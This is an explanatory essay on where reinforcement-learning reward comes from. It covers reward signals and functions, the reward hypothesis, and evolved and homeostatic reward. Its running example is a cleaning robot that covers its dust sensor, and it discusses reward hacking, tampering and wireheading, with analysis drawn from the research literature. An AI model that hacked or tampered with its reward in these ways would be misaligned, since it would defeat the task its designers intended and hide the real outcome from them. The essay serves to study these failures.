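# Is Reward Given to a Reinforcement Learner or Inferred by It? What the Answer Means for Specifying Reward

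## What reward is in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct actions. After the program acts, it receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour actions that lead to a larger total reward. Engineers have trained programs this way to play Go and drive simulated racing cars, and they now use the method on language models. Psychologists and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to describe how animals learn.

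In all of these uses, the reward represents the goal, but researchers disagree about where it comes from. On the usual account, the world outside the learner supplies it. Critics reply that the world only changes state, so the learner must derive reward from those changes or treat reward as evidence about something it cannot see.

### Agent, environment and return

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some *state* $S_t$ and the agent takes an *action* $A_t$. One step later, the environment is in a new state $S_{t+1}$ and the agent receives a reward $R_{t+1}$. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Often the agent can't access the full state and instead gets an *observation*, such as a camera image,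 which depends on the state but may leave much of it out. The agent's *policy*, $\pi$, gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose a household robot's job is to keep a room clean. A dust sensor on a shelf gives a reading from 0 (clean) to 10 (filthy), and a short program subtracts the reading from 10 to get the reward. The state includes the actual amount of dust in the room and whether anything is covering the sensor, but the robot observes only the reading. Its only two actions are tidying, which removes two units of dust per step until none remains, and dropping a cloth over the sensor, which keeps the reading at 0 from then on. The room starts at a dust level of 8, and no new dust arrives.

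The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and close to 1 a reward far in the future counts almost as much as an immediate one. The robot's discount rate is 0.9. If the robot always tidies, the readings are 6, 4, 2, 0, 0, ..., the rewards are 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, ..., and the return is 4 + 5.4 + 6.48 + 72.9 = 88.78. If it covers the sensor at once, it receives 10 at every step, and the return is 100.

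A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy: $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. The value of a state is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Under the always-tidy policy, for example, a reading of 6 has the value 94.2, and a reading of 8 has the value 4 + 0.9 × 94.2 = 88.78.

A new robot knows none of these values. *Temporal-difference learning* lets it estimate them from experience, using that same relation between neighbouring states. After each step it adjusts its estimate $V$ for the state it has just left:

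$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better one that includes one real reward. Suppose that early in training the robot has $V(8) = 50$ and $V(6) = 60$, with $\alpha = 0.1$. It tidies, the reading drops from 8 to 6, and a reward of 4 arrives. The better estimate is 4 + 0.9 × 60 = 58, the error is 8, and $V(8)$ rises to 50.8. Because the method updates one estimate using another, it can adjust before the full return is known. For a fixed policy, and with a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true values.

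To choose between actions, the robot needs an estimate for each action at each reading. A variant called Q-learning learns these by using the highest estimate available in the next state. If the robot keeps trying both actions everywhere, its estimates at a reading of 8 settle at 100 for covering the sensor and 94 for tidying (4 now, then 0.9 × 100 for covering one step later), so it covers the sensor. The algorithm has worked correctly, because its update uses only rewards, estimates and two constants, and not the amount of dust on the floor.

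### The signal, the function and what the designer wanted

In the robot's case, "reward" could mean the 4 that arrives after the first round of tidying, the rule "10 minus the reading", or the clean room that the owner wanted. Switching between these meanings causes much confusion, so each needs its own name. The *reward signal* is the number that the learning algorithm receives at a given step. The *reward function* is the rule that computes this number from states, actions or observations. The *latent objective* is the unobserved quantity that the signal should measure, in this case the real cleanliness of the room. Other names for it are true reward, true utility and basic value.

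Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make nearly the same distinctions, separating observed reward, the implemented reward function and the intended reward function. They question the standard model's assumption that a designer can attach a reward to each state so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had already described one way this assumption can fail: most systems treat the reward as something the agent experiences directly, while the task concerns a state of the outside world that the agent can check only through imperfect senses.

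The size of the signal means little on its own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, ask what a reward of 7 means, and they answer that rewards are like the written form of a sentence, whose meaning lies in the preferences over behaviour that it expresses. Triple every reward in the robot's program and add 5, and tidying comes to 316.34 and covering to 350. The order is the same, so the two reward functions mean the same thing. (Adding a constant is harmless here because the robot runs forever. In a task that can end, it may pay the agent to drag things out or to stop early.)

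There are also wishes that the usual kind of reward function cannot express, because it depends only on the present situation and not on the history. The lecture slides of Abel and Herrmann (2025), *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example "always go in the same direction". Suppose the robot visits two rooms in turn and sweeps each one either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the owner accepts either direction as long as the rooms match. Each room's sweep earns its own reward, and the rewards add up. The totals for the two matching policies therefore have the same sum as the totals for the two mixed ones, so the matching policies cannot both score higher than both mixed ones.

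### Hacking and tampering

If the owner could reward the robot based on the actual dust in the room, covering the sensor would leave the dust at 8 and give the robot a reward of 2 per step.

| Policy | Return from the sensor | Return if reward followed the real dust |
|---|---|---|
| Always tidy | 88.78 | 88.78 |
| Cover the sensor at once | 100 | 20 |

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the specified reward in a way the designer did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, one the true reward and the other the designer's proxy for it. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ and $J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$, so that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the expected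 return under one function and lowers it under the other. The two rows of the table are such a pair.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot with three rooms to clean, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it never reverses the true ranking of two sets of rooms. It becomes hackable once the robot may act at random, because cleaning the kitchen for certain has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0, while cleaning the attic half the time has a value of 0.5 on both measures. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value.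 The theorem shows that hacking is possible, but it does not predict that a particular learner will find the bad policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nonetheless treats reward hacking as an everyday practical problem. Its examples include a robot that triggers a sensor without completing the task, and it advises logging measures of the real task separately from the training reward, which would expose such behavior.

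*Reward tampering* is a narrower term for changing the reward signal, or the process that produces it, instead of doing the task. Tampering is possible because some physical thing has to compute the reward. Amodei and colleagues point out that this is true even of a board game's score, and an agent with enough reach could interfere with the sensor or the circuit. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two places where tampering can happen. The agent may interfere with the information that goes into the reward function, as the robot does with its cloth. Their example is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but this is not tampering, because the designer expected it. The agent may also interfere with the function itself, for instance by rewriting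 "10 minus the reading" as "always a million". This extreme case, in which the agent sets its own reward, is called *wireheading*.

A robot can also hack its reward without tampering. If the program instead rewards each drop in the sensor's reading, the robot can do well by repeatedly spilling dust and cleaning it up. The sensor works and the program runs as written, so the fault is in what the owner chose to reward. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that makes work for itself in this way, and another that earns reward for seeing no messes and so closes its eyes. The line between tampering and other hacking is not sharp, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state it takes as input records the tampering. For that reason, Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking. Under the definitions used here, covering the sensor is both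 tampering and hacking.

### Four answers to where reward comes from

Mathewson (2024) concludes in *The Reward Problem* that the reward signal comes from people. Even in the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, somebody decided what counted as good and wrote a function to compute it. Knowing who wrote the function doesn't settle what the reward is to the learner that receives it, and there are four answers to that question.

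- Reward is *given*: it comes from outside the agent, beyond the agent's power to change at will, and it defines the agent's task.
- Reward is *constructed*: the learner computes it from what it observes, by a rule that the learner did not choose.
- Reward is *chosen*: it depends on a goal that the learner has adopted and could change.
- Reward is *inferred*: the agent estimates a latent objective, and the reward signal is evidence about it.

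Some of the answers are compatible. For example, a learner might compute its own reward signal by a fixed rule and still treat the result as evidence.

This matters in practice to anyone who writes a reward function, because even experts get them wrong. Mathewson recounts how the developers of a racing program at Sony first rewarded it for progress around the track. The program learned to follow a fast enough opponent and collect its reward without risking a collision, so the developers had to add a reward for passing. Abel and Herrmann give a similar example in chess. Suppose the agent gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for a draw, and the designer adds small hints to speed up learning, with 0.1 for taking a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for the queen. A drawn game in which the agent takes the queen, both bishops and all eight pawns then gives a total of 1.7, while a quick win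 that takes a single pawn gives 1.1. They credit a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell with a safe way to add hints. The designer scores every position with some function $\Phi$, with finished games at zero, and adds a reward of $\gamma\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{current})$ on each move. Over a whole game the discounted hints cancel, except for a term fixed by the opening position, which no policy can affect.

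When something goes wrong, the repair depends on which of the four answers is right. If reward is given, the cloth over the sensor exposes a mistake in the task as written, and the owner has to change the program or protect the sensor. If the robot constructs its reward, the owner also has to know the rule inside the robot that turns a sensor reading into something good or bad. If the robot chooses its reward, the owner has to find out which goal it has adopted and what would make it drop that goal. If the robot infers its objective from the signal, somebody has to tell it how a dust sensor can mislead, including that a reading of 0 may mean either a clean room or a covered sensor.

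## Whether the environment supplies reward

On the standard view, the household robot receives its reward, a number, from the environment along with the new reading, even if the program that computes the number runs on a chip inside the robot. This follows from a rule about where the agent ends and the environment begins.

### The boundary rule

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. Sutton and Barto accept that animals and robots presumably compute rewards inside their bodies. They still treat this computation as external to the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily.

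The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, and the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it. A person can know how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. In the same way, the robot could hold a copy of "10 minus the reading" in memory, and the program would still count as part of the environment. The cloth doesn't break the rule either, because the robot can't set the reading to 0 directly. It can bring the reading down to 0 only through an action whose effect depends on how cloths and sensors work.

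Sutton and Barto also draw the boundary between agent and environment differently for different purposes. In one exercise they ask whether a driver's actions are pressing the pedals, applying torque to the tyres, twitching muscles, or choosing where to go. They leave the reader to decide whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. In a complicated robot, one agent's high-level decisions can be part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

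Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of machine intelligence follows the standard view and makes reward part of how an environment is defined. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, so two worlds with identical physics but different rewards count as different environments. An agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of the total reward it can expect in each computable environment, with simpler environments given more weight.

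Other researchers define the environment without reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for a Markov decision process without its reward function. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, defines an environment by its states, actions and transition probabilities and adds the task separately, so one environment can support infinitely many tasks. "The environment supplies reward" is therefore true by Legg and Hutter's definition but false by this one, and any real disagreement must be about something other than the definition.

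### What the reward hypothesis requires

The textbook also states the *reward hypothesis*, which says that all people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives over time. For example, a robot in a maze might get −1 for every step until it gets out, which teaches it to escape quickly.

The hypothesis concerns what rewards can express and leaves open what produces them. According to Hadi, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Google DeepMind researcher David Abel said at a journal club in March 2026 that the hypothesis concerns whether rewards can capture a set of preferences, and that where the preferences come from is a separate question.

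*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. It describes a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. $A \succsim B$ means that the robot's owner likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $pA + (1-p)C$ is a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. A *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the latest step, can reproduce the owner's preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

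- *Completeness*: the owner can compare any two outcomes, if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$, so preferences never run in a circle.
- *Independence*: $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana or chocolate.
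- *Continuity*: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some lottery between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory, and they guarantee a utility $u$ for every history. That already yields a reward of sorts, namely the change in utility each time a step $t$ extends the history $h$. But the agent, or whoever computes this reward, may have to remember the entire history. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because it forces utility into the form

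$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ placed in front. This is the familiar sum of an immediate reward and a discounted future.

Some reasonable goals break these axioms. Suppose the owner wants as much cleaning as possible, provided that the robot's expected safety score is at least 0. Rushing cleans one room and scores −1 for safety, while standing still cleans nothing and scores +1. Tossing a fair coin between them cleans half a room on average and scores 0, so the owner prefers the coin toss to rushing outright, which breaks the safety condition. Now mix each option half and half with standing still. The coin toss turns into rushing a quarter of the time, which cleans a quarter of a room on average. Rushing outright turns into rushing half the time, which now meets the safety condition and cleans half a room. The owner's preference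 has reversed, which independence forbids. (The numbers are those of an example by Bowling and colleagues, with a robot added.)

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that organisms have many goals of this kind, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death within a budget. The best policy may then have to be random, as it is for the robot that should rush exactly half the time. A single reward always has at least one non-random optimal policy, so it cannot make such a mixture the only optimal policy. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails, because nothing ranks organisms in different ecological niches on one scale. This second argument is weaker, because a particular grasshopper may be able to compare two outcomes even though evolution doesn't rank grasshoppers against grass.

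Attitudes to risk can also cause trouble. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of exactly 1, which is better for someone willing to give up more than 2 units of average total for each unit of variance removed. But this policy depends on the first result, so no reward based only on the latest step can make it the single best policy. Adding the first result to the state solves the problem.

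The robot that must sweep two rooms in matching directions fails for a similar reason. The direction of the first sweep can reverse the owner's preference about the second, but under temporal γ-indifference, a first step can weaken a later preference but never reverse it. Here too, recording the first direction in the state is enough to fix the problem.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had found such cases two years before the axioms. They imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learner through a reward function. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they prove that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward function. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The algorithm is efficient if rewards can take infinitely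 many values, but if they are limited to finitely many, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues generated random tasks in small random environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and they checked 200 tasks per setting to see whether a reward function could express them. Almost every setting included tasks that no reward function could express, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments even though no single function works in both. An owner who doesn't know which house the robot will clean may therefore be unable to write a reward function that works wherever it is used.

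One way around this limit is to use several numbers as the reward instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that a reward with enough dimensions can pick out any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra expressivity requires giving up at least one of their axioms.

People disagree about how much this matters for real goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that people can always measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in a common currency, and they want the field to consider other ways of describing goals. Hadi reports that when Abel presented this work, Michael DeWeese replied that brains do have a common currency, roughly dopamine, and suggested that apparent violations of the axioms might come from the shortcuts of a limited brain. That is possible,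 but a shared signal in the brain would not by itself show that a person's considered preferences satisfy all five axioms.

The theorem is neutral in the dispute over where reward comes from. Bowling and colleagues point out that the agent could compute a "received" number from its own observations, or an outside observer could send it, and they apply the result to both cases.

### Goldberg's argument

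Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, rejects the usual diagram in which an arrow marked "reward" runs from the world to the learner. His argument has three premises:

1. The world only changes state.
2. Something must translate a change of state into a score before a learner can use it.
3. The translator belongs to the learner.

He concludes that different learners can derive different rewards from the same world. When the robot tidies, dust moves from the floor into a bag. The number 4 comes from a program that subtracts the new reading from 10, not from anything in the room. A program designed to reward dust would have computed a different number from the same event.

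Barto had given much the same account earlier, with Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2005). They start from the standard diagram, in which a component of the environment called the *critic* sends out rewards. They point out that an animal's critic is in its head, so they divide the environment in two. The external environment produces sensations, and an internal environment, which contains the critic, turns these into rewards. The organism consists of the agent and this internal environment. Even a pat on the head becomes a reward only after the internal environment has processed it, and in this sense "all reward is intrinsic".

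Their simulated playroom shows how much the learner can contribute to its own reward. It is a five-by-five grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, coloured blocks and a toy monkey. The agent receives intrinsic reward when the light or sound changes, in proportion to how badly it predicted the change. The first few flicks of the switch produce a large reward, but the reward fades as the agent's predictions improve, and the agent moves on to something else. Because the same flick produces less reward for an experienced agent than for a new one, the reward function must take in what the agent has learned as well as what happens in the playroom.

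The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* restates Goldberg's argument and considers whether rewards of this kind answer it. The post argues that they don't, because the usual formulas, based on surprise or prediction error, do not explain human curiosity. This objection to particular formulas doesn't affect Barto and Şimşek's diagram, because the diagram doesn't depend on what the critic computes.

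### Whether the translator belongs to the learner

It's hard to deny that the world only changes state. Even a video game's score is a patch of pixels until something treats it as good. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a learner controls a vat of bacteria, and the learner's reward is the rate at which the vat produces a useful chemical. The rate is a fact about the vat, but an engineer decided that more of the chemical is better.

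Q-learning and similar methods need a score because they can't update without a reward. Some other methods learn instead from comparisons between pairs of actions or trajectories. But someone or something must make those comparisons, so the argument would change very little if Goldberg replaced "score" with "evaluation".

The claim that the translator belongs to the learner is less secure. The owner could put the reward program in a box on the ceiling and radio the result to the robot. The translator would then be outside the robot, and the owner could change it without touching the robot. Goldberg's claim fits animals much better than it fits machines in general.

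Even if the box on the ceiling supplies the number, the robot's learning algorithm still determines what counts as doing well. If the update rule subtracted the radioed number instead of adding it, the robot would learn to keep the number low, and the number would be a penalty instead of a reward. Hadi reports a similar remark by Abel, that a reward takes on meaning only once it enters an optimisation process, and that any single number can serve as the reward.

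### What moving the reward function changes

Suppose the robot's reward program runs in the box on the ceiling and uses only the shelf sensor's reading, which the robot also sees. The owner then moves the program into the robot, which now computes the reward itself at each step instead of receiving it. If the robot starts with the same estimates and makes the same random choices, its updates use the same numbers in the same order. The algorithm, the learned values and the best policy are unchanged, so the robot still covers the sensor.

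*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) makes a similar point about programs that learn to play video games. Engineers often shrink the screen image before the learner processes it, and one can count this step as part of the environment or the agent. Once the engineers have fixed the form in which the learner represents values, many existing algorithms behave the same either way.

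This applies to much of current practice, because the hand-written reward functions that Mathewson describes take the agent's own observations and actions as input. In such systems, the learner behaves the same way whether reward is given or constructed.

Whether the environment supplies the reward does matter if the reward function depends on something the agent cannot observe. Suppose the box on the ceiling contains a scanner that measures the real dust and radios "10 minus the dust". If the shelf sensor reads 0 but the robot then receives a reward of about 2, the robot can work out that something is covering the sensor. The radioed reward thus gives the robot information about the room as well as about how well it is doing.

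Now the owner removes the scanner and installs "10 minus the dust" in the robot. The rule hasn't changed, but the robot has lost the quantity that the rule needs. A reading of 0 could mean that the room is clean, or that a visitor has covered the sensor while the dust level is 8. If the chance of a covered sensor is one in four, the robot can only compute an expected reward for its next step:

| Next action | Room already clean (chance 3/4) | Sensor covered, dust at 8 (chance 1/4) | Expected reward |
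|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 10 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Drop a cloth | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The robot should tidy, just in case. A robot that used "10 minus the reading" would compute 10 for either action and have no reason to prefer tidying. But the estimate depends on the figure of one in four, which the robot cannot learn from the readings because a clean room and a covered sensor both produce a reading of 0. Somebody has to supply the figure, or the robot needs other evidence. So the move leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged only if the robot can observe everything the reward function depends on; otherwise, a robot that was given its reward now has to infer it.

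Jiang gives a small example in which two descriptions of the same behaviour lead to different guarantees. An agent has only one possible action and faces one of two equally likely situations, with a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the boundary lets the agent tell the situations apart, the correct values are 1 and 0. If an earlier processing step merges them, the correct value is 0.5. An agent whose only available estimate is 0.5 behaves the same way under both descriptions, but a standard theorem guarantees a return of 0.5 if the situations are merged and only −0.5 if the agent can tell them apart.

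Jiang shows that the best policy can change with the boundary between agent and environment, and that demonstrations by an expert who sees more than the learner can be completely useless to the learner. This can happen when engineers plan with a game emulator by copying its full memory, including the state of its random number generator. The planner can then predict the game fully, but some events are still random to a learner that sees only the screen.

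### An agent that sets its own reward

An obvious reply to Goldberg is that if the translator belongs to the learner, the learner could award itself the maximum for anything. If the robot could choose its own reward function and picked "always 10", every policy would have a return of 100, tidying would be no better than any other action, and the dust could stay at 8 for ever. This is close to Sutton and Barto's reason for placing the reward computation outside the agent.

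The reply works against a learner that controls its reward function, but not against one that merely contains it. The program could be stored in the robot's read-only memory, where the robot could run it at every step but never edit it. The robot would then construct its reward, but would have no more power to award itself 10 than when the number came by radio. Barto and Şimşek's organism is built this way, with its critic inside the body but outside the agent.

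Much of the disagreement between Goldberg and the textbook is therefore about what "learner" means. Goldberg means the whole animal or machine, while Sutton and Barto's agent is only the part that selects actions. They can agree that an animal's body computes its rewards by a rule that the animal did not pick.

A robot that could edit the program might still leave it alone. Suppose it could replace "10 minus the reading" with "always a million", and would never tidy again after the edit. If the robot judges the edit by the numbers it would then receive, the return is 10 million, so it makes the change. If it judges the edit by its present rule, the return is only 20 because the dust would stay. Tidying would return 88.78, so the robot keeps its program and cleans. Full control over the reward function leads to self-award only with the first way of judging, and the formal results on tampering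 depend largely on this distinction.

Building extra rewards into the learner carries a different risk. Barto and Şimşek warn that intrinsic rewards in effect redefine the problem, so an agent may pursue them at the expense of its assigned task. They suggest making these rewards temporary as one remedy. A badly chosen permanent bonus would persist, unlike the playroom agent's rewards, which fade by themselves as it learns.

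### Where the boundary lies

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan suggest why the field has trouble settling such questions. They identify three "dogmas" that most researchers assume without argument: that the environment deserves more attention than the agent, that learning means finding a solution and then stopping, and that rewards can express every goal. They want to drop the first two and qualify the third.

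Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. Q-learning doesn't fill this gap because it is only one procedure that an agent might follow. Without a general account of what agents are, researchers haven't agreed on what belongs inside the agent, and so haven't agreed on whether a reward function does.

Later work suggests that there may be no single answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take a common definition of an agent, which requires that it have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each requirement depends on a prior choice by the observer. When a person holds a stick, the observer can count the stick as part of the agent or leave it out. A broken thermostat that always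 sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having that goal, unless the observer adds some principle to rule it out.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as anything that maps a history of signals to a probability for each action, and an environment as anything that maps a history to a probability for each observation. Swapping "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. These definitions therefore give no reason to place a reward function in one rather than the other.

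The choice is not arbitrary for someone building a robot. Abel, Barreto and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work, and the swap shows only that one set of definitions treats both sides alike. Some facts stay the same wherever anyone draws the line: whether the robot sees the real dust, whether it has an action that can overwrite the reward program, and whether the owner can correct the program after a mistake. These facts determine whether the robot has to estimate its reward and whether it could tamper with that reward.

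Moving the line also doesn't explain where the reward function came from. The household robot's owner wrote its reward function. Hamidi and Deacon point out that nobody wrote one for an animal, and that theories of animal reward usually explain its origin by appealing to evolution.

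## How animals and people construct reward

Evolution favours sparrows that leave more surviving offspring, but that number changes too late and too rarely to teach a sparrow where to look for food. The sparrow needs a more immediate reward, and evolution must somehow have produced the rule that computes it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues model this process as a search over reward functions.

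### Reward that evolution selects

In their model, a learner $A$ uses a candidate reward function $r$ for a lifetime in an environment $M$, drawn from some distribution $P$. The lifetime leaves a history $h$, and a separate function $F(h)$ gives its fitness. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

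Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the learner could have. The learner never observes fitness, $F$. The search for a reward function runs across many lifetimes and captures what all the environments have in common, such as the need to eat, while learning within one lifetime captures local facts, such as where the food is. Because $\mathcal{R}$ includes a reward that copies fitness, the optimal reward can never do worse than that copy, but how much better it does depends on the learner.

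In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid, where walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it without going there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird builds a model of the grid and plans with it at every step, but the model uses only the current observation, so it doesn't record which corridors the bird has just checked.

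The candidate rewards combine two terms. The first is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it is 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 after ten steps.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
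| No reward (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that received reward only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Once the eating-only bird found a worm, its model predicted more worms in the same place, and the bird got stuck there. The best reward put most of its weight on doing something new, so the bird explored the corridors systematically.

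The best reward differs from fitness here because the learner is limited. A learner with a full record of the relevant facts, enough time and a suitable algorithm could learn the fittest behaviour from a reward that copied fitness. Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from Samuelson and Swinkels, that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by caring only about how many descendants it has, but an agent without that understanding gains from valuing food and sex as well.

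Lack of time has a similar effect. In another experiment, an agent had to find two boxes, open them and eat the food before it escaped, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was just opening and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent played with the empty boxes and had learned to open them by the time the food arrived.

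These simulations show that selection can favour a reward for exploration or play. They don't show that real birds have such a reward, since Singh and colleagues chose the candidate rewards and say that their framework is not a theory of biological learning. The behavioural evidence they review is more direct. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar space. Babies explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food.

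### Reward from bodily need

An evolved reward function can take the state of the body as an input. As Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, point out, the reward from food depends on how full the animal is as well as on the food. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a formula. The body has a *setpoint* $h_i^*$ for each variable $i$ that it regulates, such as temperature or water. The *drive* measures how far its present state $H$ is from all the setpoints, and reward is the reduction in drive when an outcome changes the state by $K$:

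$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m} \qquad r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose that only water matters, its setpoint is 10, and $n = m = 1$, so drive is the distance from 10. A drink raises the water level by 3. At level 6, the drink takes the animal to 9, the distance falls from 4 to 1, and the reward is +3. At level 9, the same drink takes it to 12, the distance grows from 1 to 2, and the reward is −1, so the reward depends on the animal's water level as well as on the drink.

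With these exponents, the drink also earns 3 at level 2, even though the animal is much thirstier at that level. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use $n > m > 1$. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, for example, the drink earns 15 at level 6 and 39 at level 2. If the animal at level 6 also has a food deficit of 4, the drink earns only about 6.6. This fits experiments in which one strong need weakens other appetites, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

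Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises discounted reward of this kind minimises its discounted distance from the setpoint. In discrete steps, the total reward rearranges to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,[D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

The animal can't change its initial drive $D(H_0)$, so it can raise its total reward only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, only the first and last states would matter, and an animal could become dangerously dehydrated without reducing its total reward, as long as it drank enough later. The proof follows from defining reward as a fall in drive, so we can't use it to determine whether brains use that definition.

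Some behavioural evidence supports this view. In one experiment, animals received a cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days they learned to counteract the drop. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns the same response, because acting before the injection prevents a larger deviation from normal temperature afterwards.

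If bodily need changes what an outcome is worth, values learned in one state may mislead the animal in another. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes rats that learned to associate one lever with sweet juice and another with very unpleasant salt water. When experimenters induced a state like salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, the rats immediately approached the salt lever. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would avoid that lever until it had tasted the salt again. Millidge and colleagues propose that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by current need, so a need for salt immediately raises the value of the salt lever.

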